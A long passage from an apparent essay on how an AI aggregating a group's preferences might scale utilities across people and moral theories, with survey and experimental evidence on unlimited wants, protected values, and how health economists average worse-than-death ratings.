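MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use two theories about population to show how much the reference point matters. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by people's average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. Suppose 8 billion people have a wellbeing of 1 each, and a plan would quadruple the population but halve the average. The total would rise by 8 billion, while the average would fall by 0.5.

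To compare these numbers, we could assume that the two theories agree about worlds with one person, where the total and the average are the same. The plan's gain is then 8 billion and its loss 0.5, so it goes ahead unless our credence in total utilitarianism is below about one in 16 billion. We could instead assume that the theories agree about worlds with 10^100 people. One more point of wellbeing for everyone in such a world raises the total by 10^100 and the average by 1, so we divide total utilitarianism's numbers by 10^100. The plan's gain shrinks to 8 × 10^−91, and the plan is rejected unless our credence in average utilitarianism is below about one in 10^90. If we have equal credence in both theories, the plan goes ahead only when the reference world has fewer than 16 billion people.

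Total utilitarianism is in Ana's position because its stakes keep growing with the size of the world. Armstrong adds a theory whose stakes grow much faster, because it defines value as average wellbeing multiplied by two to the power of the population. If all three theories agree about small worlds, this one dominates the choice of whether to create 10,000 people, even if it is extremely unlikely to be true, because its multiplier is 2^10,000, or about 10^3,010.

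The same problem arises for views about humanity's long-term future. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe linear views, on which the greatest achievable value grows in proportion to available resources. They estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way but spread no further would therefore be worth a 20-billionth as much as a best feasible future. On a view where value levels off, that fraction could be, say, 0.9.

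Suppose a decision-maker who gives these two views equal weight can either secure such a society for certain or take a gamble that leads to a best feasible future with probability p and to extinction otherwise. If both views run from 0 at extinction to 1 at the best feasible future, the certain option scores about 0.9 in total and the gamble scores 2p, so the gamble is better only if p is above 45%. If both views instead run from 0 at extinction to 1 at the Milky Way society, the best feasible future scores 20 billion on the linear view, and the gamble is better whenever p is above about one in ten billion. The levelling-off view therefore has a substantial effect on the choice under the first scale but almost none under the second.

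A bounded view is like Ben's only if it bounds the difference that humanity makes and humanity can get close to that bound. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if the bound instead applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains many other civilizations, humanity can change that value only slightly. Over such a small interval the curve is almost straight, so the view is linear for practical purposes.

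### Equal say

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord judge methods of scaling by a principle of equal say, which requires that moral theories in which we have equal credence get equal influence over our decisions. The matching requirement for people is that those who count equally get equal influence. Equalizing their scales does not imply that Ana's best outcome is as good for her as Ben's is for him. One can equalize the scales for fairness while accepting that one person has more at stake, or because no real comparison exists and the group still needs a common scale.

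To measure influence, they begin with someone who is indifferent between all options and so can't affect the result. Other people have more say the further their utilities are from indifference. Suppose we measure this distance by the largest change to any single utility. If a person's utilities for two options are −4 and 1, the nearest indifferent utilities are −1.5 for both, which changes each by 2.5, or half her range of 5. The distance is always half the range, so people who are equally far from indifference have equal ranges.

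Other measures of distance lead to other rules. The three philosophers favor ordinary straight-line distance, which makes everyone's variance equal. If all divisions between Ana and Ben count equally as options, she gets 940 units under this rule and he gets 60. But a one-in-a-million credence that there are a billion times more resources cuts her weight about a millionfold instead of a thousandfold.

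The range has one practical advantage over these alternatives. Armstrong shows in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that listing the same option twice can change the variance or the average, but never the minimum or maximum. With the other rules, the AI also has to decide how to count options that differ only in a trivial detail, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal.

Armstrong is most attracted to a rule that starts the scale at the average option instead of the worst. The difference between the average and the best is set to 1 for everyone, which reflects how much an agent can improve on acting at random. When all divisions count equally, Ana's average is 500 units and Ben's is a utility of 0.99, so her scale covers 500 units and his covers the last 0.01 of his utility. The AI gives her 915 units and him 85, and she would need to gain about 1,935 units to outweigh Ben losing his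 tenth unit. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject this rule because it favors anyone who finds most options nearly ideal and a few terrible over someone with exactly the opposite preferences.

People with equal say over their whole ranges can have unequal say in a particular decision. Ana's 20 units counted for less than one of Ben's because the project concerned a fiftieth of her range and a twenty-sixth of his. Scaling by the range can also give a view too much weight, as it did with the absolute ban on lying in Sophie's case.

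### Multiplying gains instead of adding them

In 1950, John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems that needs no common scale. For each option, the AI calculates how much utility each person gains compared with a fallback, the outcome if they fail to agree. It then chooses the option with the largest product of these gains. If Ana multiplies all her utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times larger, so the choice stays the same.

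With a fallback of nothing for either person, the AI maximizes:

product = x × (1 − exp(−(1,000 − x)/10))

The product is largest when Ana gets about 954 units and Ben about 46, almost the same split as with the attainable range. The two methods nearly agree because Ben is easily satisfied. In an example from Peitler and Schlag, two people must agree on a number a between 0 and 1, which gives one person a utility of 1 − a and the other a^0.4. Maximizing the sum of the utilities gives the first person 0.78 and the second 0.54, while maximizing the product gives them 0.71 and 0.61.

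The product doesn't require a best outcome for Ana, so remote possibilities can't reduce her weight as they did with the range. The product depends on the proportion by which each person's gain changes. Ben's drop from 10 units to 9 lowers his utility by 6.1%, and Ana's must rise by 6.5% to make up for it. That takes 6.5 more units if she has 100, and about 33 more if she has 500. The 20 units she would gain therefore outweigh Ben's loss only if she already has fewer than about 307.

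The result depends instead on the fallback, which is what each person would have without an agreement. If Ben would have 20 units and Ana nothing, his share rises from 46 to 65. If Ana would have 500 units and Ben nothing, his share falls to 39.

In return, nobody ends up below the fallback. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* prefers Nash's method to normalized sums for this reason, and gives an example with two people much like Ana and Ben. Alice has 10 units and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either person's aims. Alice's utility is the number of units spent on her. Bob's utility has diminishing returns, since r units from one person add √(2r) to it. If each spends only on their own aims, Alice's utility is 10 and Bob's is 3.2. With that as the fallback, the largest product gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.8. Both gain because Alice's first units for Bob help him a great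 deal, and Bob spends most of his units on her.

When an AI already makes the group's decisions, the right fallback is often unclear. Using what people could achieve alone favors those who are already rich. If the fallback is what people threaten to do, they have a reason to threaten harm, because a worse fallback for others improves their own position.

The product violates independence, as does a curve applied to people's expected utilities. Peitler and Schlag show that the product ranks a coin toss for a single prize above giving the prize to either person.

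### The divisions compared

The last column of the table shows how many units Ana, starting with none, must gain to outweigh Ben's drop from 10 units to 9.

| Method | Ana's share of 1,000 | Ben's share | Gain Ana needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at 100 units | 100 | 900 | 3.9 |
| Curve with midpoint 10 | 910 | 90 | 0.40 |
| Curve with midpoint 100 | 930 | 70 | 4.0 |
| Curve with midpoint 1,000 | 941 | 59 | 40 |
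| Attainable range of 1,000 units | 954 | 46 | 39 |
| Expected range, with a one-in-a-million credence in a billion times more | 885 | 115 | 38,700 |
| Equal variance | 940 | 60 | 160 |
| Equal distance from average to best | 915 | 85 | 1,935 |
| Reference range of 0 and 10 units | 995 | 4.6 | 0.61 |
| Reference range of 0 and 100 units | 977 | 23 | 3.9 |
| Equal marginal utility at 10 units | 990 | 10 | 1.05 |
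| Nash product, fallback of nothing for both | 954 | 46 | any gain |
| Nash product, fallback of 20 units for Ben | 935 | 65 | none is enough, as Ben would fall below his fallback |
| Nash product, fallback of 500 units for Ana | 961 | 39 | more than 500, to pass her fallback |

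## Surveys and experiments: how many people want without limit or refuse every trade

The choice between a cap, a curve and a reference range matters mainly if some people have preferences like Ana's or Clara's. Psychologists have asked thousands of people how much money, happiness or life they would ideally have, and smaller groups whether they would ever trade away something they hold dear. Many people give answers that sound like Ana's or Clara's. But the answers to most of these questions don't show whether someone is like Ana or like Ben, and most people who call a value absolute don't behave as Clara's ranking predicts.

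### How much money people want

*Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2022) surveyed 7,860 people in 42 community samples across six continents. Participants imagined an absolutely ideal life and then chose one of eight hypothetical lotteries. The prizes rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) explains that the study used a lottery because people might otherwise think about the long hours or crimes it could take to get rich. Every lottery had the same chance of winning, so nobody had a reason to pick a smaller prize for better odds.

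In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. The share who chose the top prize, $100 billion, ranged from 8% to 39% across countries. Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, puts the overall share below 25%. Choices seem to have a second peak at the top prize. Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth*, reports that they peaked between $1 million and $10 million and fell to a small number at $1 billion, but that a significant number of people chose $100 billion.

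In the first study, 32% of Americans and 8% of Chinese participants chose the top prize. In the second, the share ranged from 11% in Russia to 39% in Indonesia, and it was higher in countries where people accept large differences in power and put the group before the individual. The richest countries did not have the highest share of people with unlimited wants. Those who chose the top prize tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. They were also more likely to say they would spend the money on social problems, though most would have spent it on themselves.

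Ana would choose the top prize, but so would Ben, because more is always at least slightly better for him. With equal odds, the choice shows only how people rank the prizes, not how much risk they would take to get a bigger one. A choice between $10 million for certain and a 1% chance of $100 billion would tell us more. The gamble averages $1 billion, so someone who values every dollar equally would take it, while someone with little left to gain after $10 million would refuse. Even a long series of such questions could not prove that a person's utility has no bound, since any finite set of answers is consistent with a high enough bound. The menu also had a largest prize, so a person who wanted $500 billion and no more would have counted as having unlimited wants.

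For these reasons, the share who chose $100 billion probably overstates how many people have unbounded utility for money. But the survey could also have missed some of these people, since the money was hypothetical and some may have named a modest sum because a larger one seemed greedy. A woman who needs only $1 million for her own ideal life might still want to save lives without limit.

Even if few people have unbounded utility, many groups could include someone who does. If only 2% of people have it, a random group of 20 has a 33% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 200 has a 98% chance. If the AI adds up utilities with fixed weights, one such person is enough to make the shared objective fanatical, as Beckstead and Thomas showed.

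### The economists' reply

Bain writes that economists who responded to the survey mostly pointed to earlier work by Richard Easterlin. Between 1975 and 1991, a large American survey asked people which of ten goods they had and which they wanted. The list included a vacation home, a second car and nice clothes. Easterlin concluded that wants rise with income, so people keep wanting about two more of the goods than they have.

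Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the answers of all 11,865 participants, whereas Easterlin had used selected subsets. About a third had no unfulfilled wants among the survey's ten goods, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. Reviewers objected that ten goods can't include everything a person might want. Bain calls this a double standard, because economists accept the same ten goods as evidence that wants are insatiable. That's fair, but the objection is still sound, because someone who owns all ten goods may want an eleventh. The survey's questions about wealth are better evidence, because money can also buy goods that aren't on the list. Only about half of the participants wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average.

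One journal editor, an economics professor, told Bain and Bongiorno that very few economists believe in "literal non-satiation". The textbook principle that resources are scarce requires only that people want more than there is now, which is true of a group of Bens who have two units each.

Data on well-being don't settle whether utility has a bound. Reported well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, in rich and poor countries alike, with no clear point at which it levels off. A logarithm has no upper bound, but nobody's income is high enough to distinguish a logarithm from a curve that flattens at much higher incomes.

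### Ideal happiness and ideal lifespans

Money is only a means, so unlimited wants might show up more clearly for health, happiness or life itself. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions to choose their ideal level of several good things. They repeated the study in 27 countries and kept 5,650 people after excluding those who failed an attention check. On scales from 0 to 100, people's average ideals for themselves were mostly between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten wanted maximum happiness.

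The happiness scale ran from "only sadness" to "only happiness", so someone who chose 80 may have wanted a little sadness in life rather than less happiness. A scale that stops at 100 also can't detect unbounded utility. Two other questions had no upper limit. On the one about intelligence, a few people asked for an IQ above 1,000, which distorted the average. Hornsey and colleagues winsorized the answers, counting any above 228, the highest IQ on record, as 228. The average was then about 123.

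People asked for their ideal lifespan could write "forever". A single such answer makes the average infinite, so Hornsey and colleagues reported medians. In the first study, the median ideal lifespan was 90 years if people aged normally and 120 if a pill guaranteed eternal youth. With the pill, 29.3% of people wanted to live forever.

Wanting to live forever comes closer to Ana's preferences than choosing $100 billion does, but it doesn't require unbounded utility. If each century of life is worth half as much to someone as the one before, she will always want another century, even though all of them together are worth only twice as much as the first.

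Ideals also varied with culture. Hornsey and colleagues predicted that people would want less in countries shaped by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism, which teach moderation. In both studies, the median ideal lifespan with eternal youth was 100 years in those countries and 150 elsewhere. A habit of avoiding extreme answers could explain part of the difference on the 0-to-100 scales. But the lifespan question had no scale, and people in Indonesia and the Philippines, which have other religious traditions, gave some of the highest ratings. Medians for single countries are less reliable. Peru's rose from 150 years in the first study to 500 in the second, while China's fell from 199.5 to 120.

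A person can want one thing without limit and be easily satisfied with another. Indonesia had the largest share of people who chose the $100 billion prize, but the median Indonesian in Hornsey's sample wanted only 100 years of life, even with eternal youth. A single unlimited want makes a person's utility unbounded, so an AI would have to ask about more than money.

### Values that people call absolute

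Psychologists call a value protected when its holder refuses to trade it for anything else, which is similar to what others call a sacred value. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that such values express absolute rules about actions rather than judgments about consequences. If so, people with a protected value should care little about how much harm an action does, and should think the rule binds them whatever others do. They should also react to proposed trades with anger, or deny that any trade is necessary. In five studies, Baron and Spranca found that each of these attitudes was associated with resistance to trade-offs.

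The anger extends to people who only think about a trade. In a 2000 experiment, Philip Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital director deciding whether to pay for a dying boy's expensive transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs. Participants thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the boy. When he instead had to choose which of two dying boys to save, they thought better of him for taking his time. Tetlock calls the first choice a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against money, and the second a tragic trade-off, because it sets one sacred value against another.

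Absolute refusals are common. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked 50 students whether each of 13 actions could be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. On average, 57% said no. The share was 28% for eating tuna when the fishing boats kill dolphins, 58% for cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest, and 90% for a company dumping its trash in a river.

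These students sound like Clara, but if they ranked outcomes as she does, they would have to accept trades that people with protected values tend to refuse. Clara wants as much forest as possible, so she would let a logging company clear 100 square miles if that saved 1,000, or even 101. In another experiment, Baron and Leshner asked how much harm people would be willing to cause to prevent a larger harm of the same kind. The average limit was between 40% and 50% of the harm prevented, and people with more protected values set lower limits. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, had found the same link in three experiments. An AI that put the area of standing forest first in a list, as it would for Clara, would fell trees that these people want it to leave alone.

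Many people also say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. If we took that literally, the first entry in such a person's list would have only two values, one for an intact forest and one for a violated rule. Under range normalization, felling a single tree would then move the score by its entire range, as the lie did in Sophie's absolutist theory. Once that tree was gone, the rest of the forest would have no protection.

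People who say they would refuse every trade probably don't mean it literally. In *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin (2007) compared two ways of measuring people's preferences. One reproduced the insensitivity to quantity, but with the other, people with protected values were more sensitive to quantity than everyone else.

### When absolute claims give way

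Baron and Leshner tried to persuade people to give up their absolute claims. They first asked the 50 students to think of a benefit that would justify each action they had ruled out. The students thought of one in about half the cases, but withdrew only about a tenth of their absolute claims. In a later online experiment with 63 people, the share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on items for which people had to look for counterexamples, and barely changed on the other items.

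Clara could have accepted most of the counterexamples in that experiment. For 20 of the 51 absolute claims that Baron and Leshner challenged, people thought of a trade within the same value, such as sacrificing one species to save several others, which someone with a lexical value can accept. They thought of a benefit of another kind, such as saving human lives by sacrificing a species, for only nine claims. The benefit was unclear in four cases, and people could think of none in the other 18. After the challenge, people still held two thirds of the 51 claims.

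People had little difficulty with conflicts between protected values. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine being president of the United States and having to cut one of two programs, for example famine relief or the protection of endangered species. When both programs involved protected values, people gave one of them priority in 53% of cases, about as often as with ordinary programs. They thought it wrong to cut either program in only 7% of cases. They were twice as likely as with ordinary programs to say that such choices can always be avoided, which suggests that some absolute claims last only because people don't expect to face a conflict. But the results are no evidence against lexical values, because a person can rank two things above any amount of money and still trade them against each other.

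Small risks are a better test, because Clara refuses any risk to the forest for the sake of money. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether a regulator should approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches to the extinction of several species, and the benefits from cheaper farming to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. Baron and Leshner counted a value as protected if the person said that the wheat was acceptable only without any harm, or not even then. When the benefit was certain, people approved the wheat in the following share of cases:

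| Probability of the harm | Value not protected | Value protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People who had just ruled out any harm therefore accepted a tiny risk of it almost half the time. Some of their absolute answers can't have meant much, since 11% of answers still qualified as protected when the only harm was a stomach ache for one eater in a million.

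Baron and Leshner mention that the answers could be reconciled if people treat very small probabilities as zero, much as Lee-Stronach proposed for theories with lexical priorities. The size of the harm then shouldn't matter as long as its probability stays the same. But it did matter in a further experiment with 52 people. Those with protected values accepted a one-in-ten-million risk of a single instance of harm more than half the time, and became less willing as the number of instances rose to 125. This result is weakened by the questionnaire's design, which did not let anyone rate a worse case more favourably than a milder one, so careless answers would also have looked like sensitivity to the size of the harm.

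Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". That fits some of their participants better than others, since more than half the refusals in the table held even at one in ten million. The participants were also mostly students and internet users, and their answers had no consequences for them.

The experiments do suggest a way to find a finite M for someone like Clara, where M is how many times more the whole forest matters to her than all the money she could get. Suppose a woman would accept a one-in-ten-million risk to the forest for all that money, but not a one-in-100,000 risk. Then her M is between 100,000 and 10 million. Baron and Leshner suggest extrapolating from small risks like this, though they don't know whether people would accept the results. The woman might not, because range normalization with an M that large would give her almost no influence over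 anything except the forest.

### Offers that harden a refusal

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict*, asked Israelis and Palestinians in experiments about compromises over issues they considered sacred. Adding material incentives to a compromise increased violent opposition to it, which suggests that participants who refused were not just holding out for a very high price. Opposition decreased when the other side made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values.

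Clara's ranking doesn't predict this either. Suppose a deal means losing 1% of the forest. Her list for the deal is (0.99, 0) without payment and (0.99, 100) with a payment of $100. She rejects both, but she finds the paid version slightly less bad. The same is true at any finite M. In any ranking that counts money as a good, adding money can't make a deal worse.

The participants seem to have judged the exchange as well as its outcome. Many people find it degrading to sell something sacred, but giving it up can be honourable if the other side makes an equally painful sacrifice. This fits Tetlock's distinction between taboo and tragic trade-offs. An AI could represent such preferences by treating a sale and a mutual sacrifice as different outcomes, even if the same land changes hands. It would then have to predict how people would interpret each offer. If it considered only the amounts of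 land and money, it might keep raising its payment and provoke more opposition each time.

Scott Atran, in a passage reproduced in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), reports that offers of money or of a life free from political violence can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, even when the value at stake has no religious origin, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod contrast their random surveys of the populations involved in the Middle East conflict with the usual reliance on American college students. People who live with a conflict may well hold their values more firmly than those students do.

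One limit of these findings is that Atran and his colleagues measured people's stated willingness to support or use violence, and someone can be furious at an offer and still accept it later. *What Sustains Wars*, a recent review of research on the will to fight, says that attempts to buy off committed fighters could backfire, but adds that competition for power between groups may also involve much calculation.

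### Calling a value sacred to gain influence

If an AI gives people more influence over whatever they call sacred, some will falsely call something sacred. How much they gain depends on the method. Suppose everyone in the earlier group actually cares equally about all ten yes-or-no issues it has to decide, including the forest. Ruth wants to keep the forest and falsely tells the AI that it is sacred to her. The table shows how many honest opponents she can then match on the forest and how much influence she keeps over the other nine issues.

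| Method | Opponents she can match | Her influence on the other nine issues |
|---|---|---|
| Range normalization | 10 | none |
| Equal variance, if half the options fell the forest | 3 | none |
| Equal variance, if one option in 10,000 fells it | 150 | none |
| Curve with a midpoint of 10 points | 16 | almost none while the forest stands |
| Reference range set by one ordinary issue | 1,000 | unchanged |
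| Forest first in a list | any number | the same as anyone's, but only in ties |
| Nash product, with a standing forest as the fallback | any number | unchanged |

For the curve and the reference range, Ruth claims that the forest is worth 1,000 times as much to her as any other issue. The curve's figure assumes that every other issue is worth one point and that five of the nine are decided as she wants. Claiming a million instead would hardly increase her influence under the curve, but would multiply it by a thousand under the reference range. Under the Nash product, she can veto felling the forest by saying that no gain on the other issues would make up for losing it, because every plan to fell it would then leave her below her fallback.

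Under range normalization, Ruth's lie about the forest takes away her say on every other issue. Suppose 12 of the other members want to fell the forest and eight want to keep it. If Ruth is honest, felling wins by 1.2 to 0.9. If she lies, keeping the forest wins by 1.8 to 1.2. She loses little by lying only if she can tell that the other nine votes won't be close. If all 21 members lie about the forest, felling wins by 12 to 9, as it would if everyone were honest, but the AI then has no information about what anyone wants on the other nine issues.

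The AI would do better if it could recognize false claims, even when lying has some downside for the liar. Some absolute claims are clearly not tactical. Baron and Leshner's participants had nothing to gain from theirs, and Baron and Leshner also read an earlier experiment by Baron and Spranca as evidence against mere posturing. But Baron and Leshner expect people to exaggerate in negotiations, so they think "nonnegotiable" demands may give way more easily than the values in their experiments. Behavior is a poor guide to sincerity, because someone with a protected value for endangered species may buy products that harm those species and feel guilty afterwards.

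Someone holding out for money should become easier to satisfy as the payment rises, and should care little about a concession with no material value. Ginges and colleagues found instead that people became harder to satisfy when offered more money, and softened when the other side made a purely symbolic concession. Bargaining could explain the first result, since a negotiator might act insulted to raise the price, but it explains the second less easily.

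An AI could ask such questions of everyone who calls a value sacred, along with questions about tiny risks and about trades within the same value. The answers would be most informative if people didn't yet know how the AI would use them. Once Ruth learned that accepting a one-in-ten-million risk to the forest would reduce her influence over it, she would have a reason to refuse that risk too.

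## Records from health and environmental valuation: how extreme answers were averaged

For more than forty years, health economists have been averaging extreme answers from people who gain nothing by exaggerating. They ask the public to rate states of illness on a scale where 0 is dead and 1 is full health. They then multiply a state's average rating by the time a patient spends in it to get quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which health services use to decide which treatments to fund. Some people rate severe states so far below death that one answer can outweigh everybody else's. Environmental economists have a similar problem with people who refuse to put any price on a species or habitat.

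### Trading years of life for health

Many of these ratings come from the time trade-off (TTO), which George Torrance and colleagues developed in 1972. *Protocols for TTO Valuations of Health States Worse than Dead* (Tilling, Devlin and Tsuchiya, 2008) reviewed 369 studies that used it. An interviewer offers the respondent a choice between ten years in some state of illness and a shorter time in full health, each followed by death. The interviewer then changes the shorter time until the respondent finds the two options equally good. If that happens at two years, the state scores 2/10 = 0.2.

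The question fails when someone considers the state worse than being dead, because he would rather have no time at all than ten years of it. Interviewers then asked him to choose between dying at once and living for 10 − x years in the bad state and x years in full health, and looked for the x that made him indifferent. If v is the value of the state, indifference means that x × 1 + (10 − x) × v = 0, so v = −x/(10 − x). Someone who needs five healthy years to accept five bad ones gives the state a value of −1.

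Torrance put the healthy years before the illness. A British study in the 1990s reversed the order because respondents might otherwise imagine ending their lives before the illness began, which would make their answers meaningless.

The formula has no lower limit. A respondent who would not accept any time in the state gives it a value of minus infinity, and one such answer makes the average minus infinity too. In practice, the smallest unit of time used in the interview determines the lowest possible value. The British study used three-month steps, so its lowest possible value was −9.75/0.25 = −39. Tilling and colleagues calculate that the lowest value would have been −9 with one-year steps and −119 with one-month steps.

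Suppose nine people rate a state at 0.2 and a tenth rates it at −39. The average is −3.72. If the tenth person refuses even the shortest time on offer, the average would be −0.72 with steps of a year and −11.72 with steps of a month, although her view is the same. If the economists instead count her answer as −1, the average is 0.08 and the state moves from worse than death to better. A drug that kept a patient alive in this state for ten more years would lose 37 QALYs if the average were −3.72 and gain 0.8 if it were 0.08. The zero point therefore determines whether a longer life counts as a benefit, whereas on an ordinary utility scale it is arbitrary.

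The time trade-off effectively uses the range from dead to full health as its reference, and it has the same weakness as in the example of the woman who wanted a piano. Someone who places little value on extra healthy years needs a great many of them to make up for a bad year, so she gives extremely low scores and gets an enormous weight.

### Three repairs and the people in the middle

Most researchers avoided the problem by never asking. In 333 of the 369 studies, they assumed that every state was better than death. Only 29 studies allowed values below zero, and in 19 of those the researchers rescaled the negative values, nearly always to fit between −1 and 0. They had three main ways of doing it:

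| Healthy years needed (x) | Raw value | Curve | Divided by 39 | Truncated at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.003 | −0.11 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.50 | −0.026 | −1 |
| 8 | −4 | −0.80 | −0.10 | −1 |
| 9.75 | −39 | −0.975 | −1 | −1 |

The curve replaces each negative value v with v/(1 − v), which simplifies to −x/10. It has the same form as the curve that levelled off Ana's losses, but its midpoint is 1 instead of 100. The British study and *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* both used it, and the Canadian paper also tested dividing by 39 as an alternative. *Population preference values for health states in relapsed or refractory B-precursor acute lymphoblastic leukemia* describes a British study that used truncation, replacing every value below −1 with −1 before averaging.

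All three repairs treat the most extreme respondent almost identically, but they differ in how they treat people with moderate views. Suppose five people rate a state at 0.6, and five others would accept five years in it only if they also got five healthy years. The average is −0.2 with truncation, 0.05 with the curve and 0.29 with division by 39. The choice of repair therefore determines whether the state is rated worse than death on average, even though nobody in this group gave an answer anywhere near −39.

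The repairs can also contradict a person's own answer. A man who says that eight healthy years would just make up for two bad ones is indifferent between that life and dying at once. After truncation, the two bad years count as −2 and the healthy ones as 8, so the life is valued at 6 QALYs. With the curve, it is valued at 6.4. If he also had to give up something small to live that life, he would refuse, but the analysis would still rank it above dying at once. In Ana's case, a bounded curve conflicted with ex ante Pareto only when there was risk. Here the conflict arises without any risk, because the repair changes the value of each year separately before adding the years up.

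According to Tilling and colleagues, Donald Patrick and colleagues warned in 1994 that transformed negative values are no longer utilities on the same scale as positive ones, so it is unclear what an average of the two means. Tilling and colleagues also doubt there is anything special about −1, since a year of extreme pain might be as bad as two years of full health are good. Richardson and Hawthorne proposed a much higher floor of −0.25 in 2001 because they believed nobody could experience a state as bad as −1.

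### Comparisons on real answers

Lamers (2007), in *The transformation of utilities for health states worse than death*, compared the three repairs using survey data on the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that describes a person's health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Its older version has three levels for each of these five dimensions, which makes 243 possible states. Researchers ask people to value some of the states and use a statistical model to estimate the rest. The resulting list of values for all the states is called a value set.

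Lamers found that the models' average error was largest with truncation and smallest with the linear repair. This supports the linear repair less than it seems to, because dividing by 39 squeezes most negative answers close to zero and leaves less variation for the models to predict. Lamers concluded that the choice of method is arbitrary and changes the value set, and suggested that researchers consider medians.

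The median in the ten-person example is 0.2 however low the tenth answer is. It would stay at 0.2 if four of the ten said −39 and fall to −39 if six did, because an answer shared by a majority sets the median whatever the minority says. In 2007, Peep Stalmeier and colleagues proposed a method that gives minorities some influence. It asks only whether a state is better than, worse than or equal to death, and averages the answers as 1, −1 and 0. If 70% of people say better, 20% equal and 10% worse, the state scores 0.6. No single person can dominate this average, but a state that everyone finds barely preferable to death gets the maximum score of 1.

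The order in which answers are averaged and divided matters as much as how extreme answers are adjusted. *Revisiting United States valuation of EQ-5D states* (2011) compares three estimators on American data, including one that averages people's ratios and one that takes the ratio of two averages. The three estimators rated 203, 42 and 3 of the 243 health states as worse than death. The paper rejects the first result as implausible and recommends either of the other two estimators over the original value set, which used transformed answers. The estimated QALY losses still differed by about 37% between those two.

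The ten people's answers show why the results can differ so much. Each of the nine would exchange ten years in the state for two healthy years, and the tenth needs 9.75 healthy years to make up for a quarter of a year in it. If we pool the years before dividing, the state's value is (9 × 2 − 9.75)/(9 × 10 + 0.25), or about 0.09, instead of −3.72. Even if the tenth person would accept no time in the state, the result is 8/90, still about 0.09. Pooling keeps the average finite without a cap or a curve, but it does so by giving less weight to people who would accept less time in the state, so those who dread it most get the least weight.

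### A question that stops at −1

Researchers have since changed the question so that nobody can answer below −1. In 2006, Angela Robinson and Anne Spencer suggested adding healthy years to the start of both options, so that people have something to give up even when a state is worse than death. In an example from *The QALY is ableist*, someone is indifferent between five years in perfect health and ten years in perfect health followed by ten in the bad state. She would give up five healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, so the state's value is −0.5.

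This extra time confused people when interviewers used it for every state. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* reports inconsistent answers and strong framing effects. The composite method therefore keeps the original question for states better than death and adds ten healthy years only for states that are worse. A respondent who gives up all ten gives the state a value of −1, the lowest possible. Adding 20 years would lower that floor to −2, and adding five would raise it to −0.5, so the design still sets the floor, as the three-month steps did. *The QALY is ableist* describes the usual limit of −1 as "rather arbitrarily" chosen.

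Some of the extreme answers in the old data may have come from the way the questions were asked. Tilling and colleagues cite work by Stalmeier and others on the British data, which found that the gap in value between neighbouring states just above or below death, which is scored as zero, was at least twice as large as elsewhere on the scale. People may really see a difference that large, or the switch to a different question at that point may have pushed their answers apart.

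Critics of the composite method noticed that the average of the negative answers hardly fell as health states became more severe. Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022) offer an explanation in *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation in negative composite time trade-off values*. Suppose one person rates a state at −0.6 and two others rate it at 0.1. In a worse state, the first says −0.8 and the others −0.1. Everyone's rating has fallen, yet the average of the negative ratings has risen from −0.6 to −0.33 because it now includes two mild ratings, so studying only the extreme answers can easily mislead.

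Because the question has a floor of −1, many respondents give that same answer. It could mean exactly −1, or −5, or that no amount of healthy life would be enough. Many researchers handle this with a Tobit model, which treats −1 as "−1 or lower" and estimates how far below it people would have gone. Suppose people's true values for a state follow a bell curve with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. About 16% of them will answer −1, and the recorded answers will average −0.46. The model recovers the true average of −0.5, in effect counting the people at the floor as −1.26 on average.

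People whose answers were at the floor regain some of the influence they lost to truncation. But the figure of −1.26 comes from the distribution of everyone else's answers and an assumption that answers follow a bell curve. The model would assign the same figure to a woman who would refuse any time in the state, whatever she was offered in return, since her answer looks the same as every other answer at the floor.

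### The value set England adopted in 2026

England has used both approaches. Its National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to fund, long relied on the value set from the 1990s interviews, with the curve applied to negative answers. In 2017, Devlin, Shah and colleagues published *Valuing health-related quality of life*, which gave a value set for a newer version of the EQ-5D with five levels per dimension and 3,125 states. NICE decided not to use it after independent reviewers questioned the quality of the data and the modelling.

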